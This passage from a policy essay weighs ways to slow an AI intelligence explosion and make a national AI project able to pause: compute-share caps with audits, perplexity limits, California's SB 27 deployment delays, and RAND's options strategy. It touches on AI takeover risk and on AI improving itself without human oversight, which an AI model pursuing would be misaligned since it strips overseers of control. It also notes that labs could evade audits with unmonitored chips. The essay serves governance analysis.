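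One signer, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). The proposals that followed would slow takeoff without putting a government in charge of research.

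In the *AI 2040* scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. Developers make all AI research public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Openness removes the secret lead that makes racing attractive, and each side can threaten to destroy the other's chips if the other cheats. *AI 2040* presents this plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan's main weakness is that rivals must agree to it before takeoff, and even in the scenario the deal comes "only in the nick of time". Publishing all research would also give many more developers the knowledge to break the deal.

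**A cap on research compute.** In November the AI Futures Project proposed a cap that companies could adopt much sooner. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) calls for each company to disclose how it uses its chips and for independent auditors to check the figures. Companies would then limit the share of compute they use to make AI more capable, and move the rest to customers and safety research. In the paper's example, a company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to arrange something more durable.

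In the simple feedback model, if λ, the effect of extra research, is 0.5, cutting research's share of compute from 64% to 15% roughly halves the speed of progress. But the cap limits only the share, so a company whose chips triple every year would be back at its old level of research compute after about 16 months. If the cap ended suddenly, companies could also switch chips back to research very quickly, which would bring some of the same danger as an overhang.

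A cap also depends on good auditing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that a company can evade almost any limit on research by using unmonitored chips. In the longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen estimate that the remaining error would be about 6% if auditors take extra precautions. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company capped at 15% could cheat by using 21% and progress about 18% faster. A state project would know how it used its own chips, but it would need the same kind of audit to convince anyone else.

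The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes moving resources away from automated AI research only after that research passes a danger threshold. This avoids giving up useful progress too early, but someone has to set the threshold and recognise when the research has passed it during a takeoff.

**Limits on capability.** OpenAI's proposal would limit the finished model rather than the chips used for research. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki suggested in November that developers promise not to pass common limits until they understand their models and have better tools to monitor them. The main measure would be perplexity, a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Stanciuc reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. On 30 November, Sam Altman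 and Greg Brockman endorsed such limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, but they also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published his company's scores and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He agreed that companies must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, but objected that perplexity measures a model after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve scientific problems and write code. He argued that a limit based on perplexity would therefore miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push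 companies towards more reinforcement learning.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, roughly estimates how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit, using models whose weights anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, these models improved 52% as fast as the best of them did (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies are similar, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress, and would probably slow it less once they put all their effort into the later stages of training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, would welcome such a limit as one measure among several but consider other proposals better.

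A bill introduced in California's legislature in December would make some limits compulsory. *Analyzing SB 27* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, describes two mechanisms that would start in April 2027. The first would cap the share of compute that the largest developers use for frontier research. The second would make a developer wait before using a new model to automate that research. During the delay, the developer could still test the model, sell it to customers and use it for safety work.

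The delay works best against a fast takeoff. If developers need three months to build each new generation of AI, a two-month delay lengthens each round of self-improvement to five months. If they need only one month, it lengthens each round to three months, three times as long as before. The main weakness is the limited reach of state law. Congress could override it, developers could try to move the work elsewhere, and California generally can't regulate the federal government. If the federal government merged the companies into its own project, that project could no longer be subject to the limits that had applied to them.

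**Keeping options open.** The think tank RAND recommends preparing for several futures rather than choosing one now. As Clark (2026) summarises it in *Import AI 473*, RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy would have the United States invest in AI safety, ways to see who is using large amounts of compute, technology to verify agreements, and emergency plans. Later leaders could then choose among strategies ranging from American dominance to a global moratorium. The right choice depends on things nobody knows yet, such as how close the danger is and whether countries can cooperate to restrain AI. RAND's strategy doesn't require a correct forecast, but preparing to slow AI development doesn't itself slow it, and a three-month takeoff would leave little time to choose. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the country is spending mostly on speeding up AI and neglecting ways to slow it down.

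The table applies some of these measures to the earlier example of a lab whose takeoff would last 12 months, with λ at 0.5 and a fixed stock of chips. For the delay, it assumes four generations of AI, three months apart.

| Measure | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| Perplexity limit, using Ivanov's estimate | At most 23 months |
| Two-month delay before using each new model for research | 20 months |
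| Research compute cut from 64% to 15% | 25 months |
| Merger of five equal labs, no pause | 5.4 months |
| Merger of five equal labs, with the same cut | 11 months |

A merged project that accepted the 15% cap would be about as fast as a separate company with no cap. If slowing takeoff were the only aim, capping the companies without merging them would be simpler.

### Who could make the project stop?

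A president who can order a pause can also end it the next day, so a project's ability to stop is credible only if its rules would hold even when its leaders wanted to continue.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board binding authority over training new models and using them for research. Her closest precedent is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which makes binding rules for reactors. But in June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. A board could hardly resist a president who could replace its members whenever they voted no. Congress could strengthen the board by funding the project one model at a time and releasing the money only after the board had approved the next step. Congress would have to know about the project to do this, and in the 1940s a few of its leaders hid the cost of the bomb from their colleagues.

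The people who judge the danger should also be separate from the people who build the AI. The Atomic Energy Commission had to promote nuclear energy from 1946, and later had to regulate the safety of nuclear power too. Congress split these jobs in 1974, after critics had complained for years that the commission was too easy on the industry. Hastings-Woodhouse would similarly have a separate team estimate the project's risks. She would also keep the analysts who track China apart from the developers, so that nobody could exaggerate Chinese progress to justify going faster.

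A halt would have to cover private developers too, or they could hire the project's staff and continue the work. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the Defense Production Act might let the government impose a ban in practice by taking control of the necessary chips, but lawyers dispute this. A law against large training runs outside the project would be a firmer basis for a halt than the act or the voluntary promises in the White House Accord. But unless it also bound the project, the law would only protect the government's monopoly.

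The project could practise stopping, much as American officials practise sending urgent warnings to the president. Their warning system cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year, and the State Department still runs drills that aim to deliver a message in under ten minutes. Halting a real training run as a drill would test whether the staff knew whom to call and whether the machines stopped, but not whether a president would give the order if China were close behind.

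A pause would be easier to sustain if China believed it was real. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the United States tell China when it has paused, show evidence of the danger if it can, and seek a treaty. She proposes that a national laboratory develop ways to verify compliance. The laboratory could do this outside the project's secret core, perhaps with other countries. American and Soviet scientists worked together in this way in 1988, when they tested methods for measuring each other's nuclear explosions. One idea is a chip that blocks forbidden computations. By one estimate, good prototypes would take about 18 months of concerted work, so a government that wanted such chips during takeoff would have to start well beforehand.
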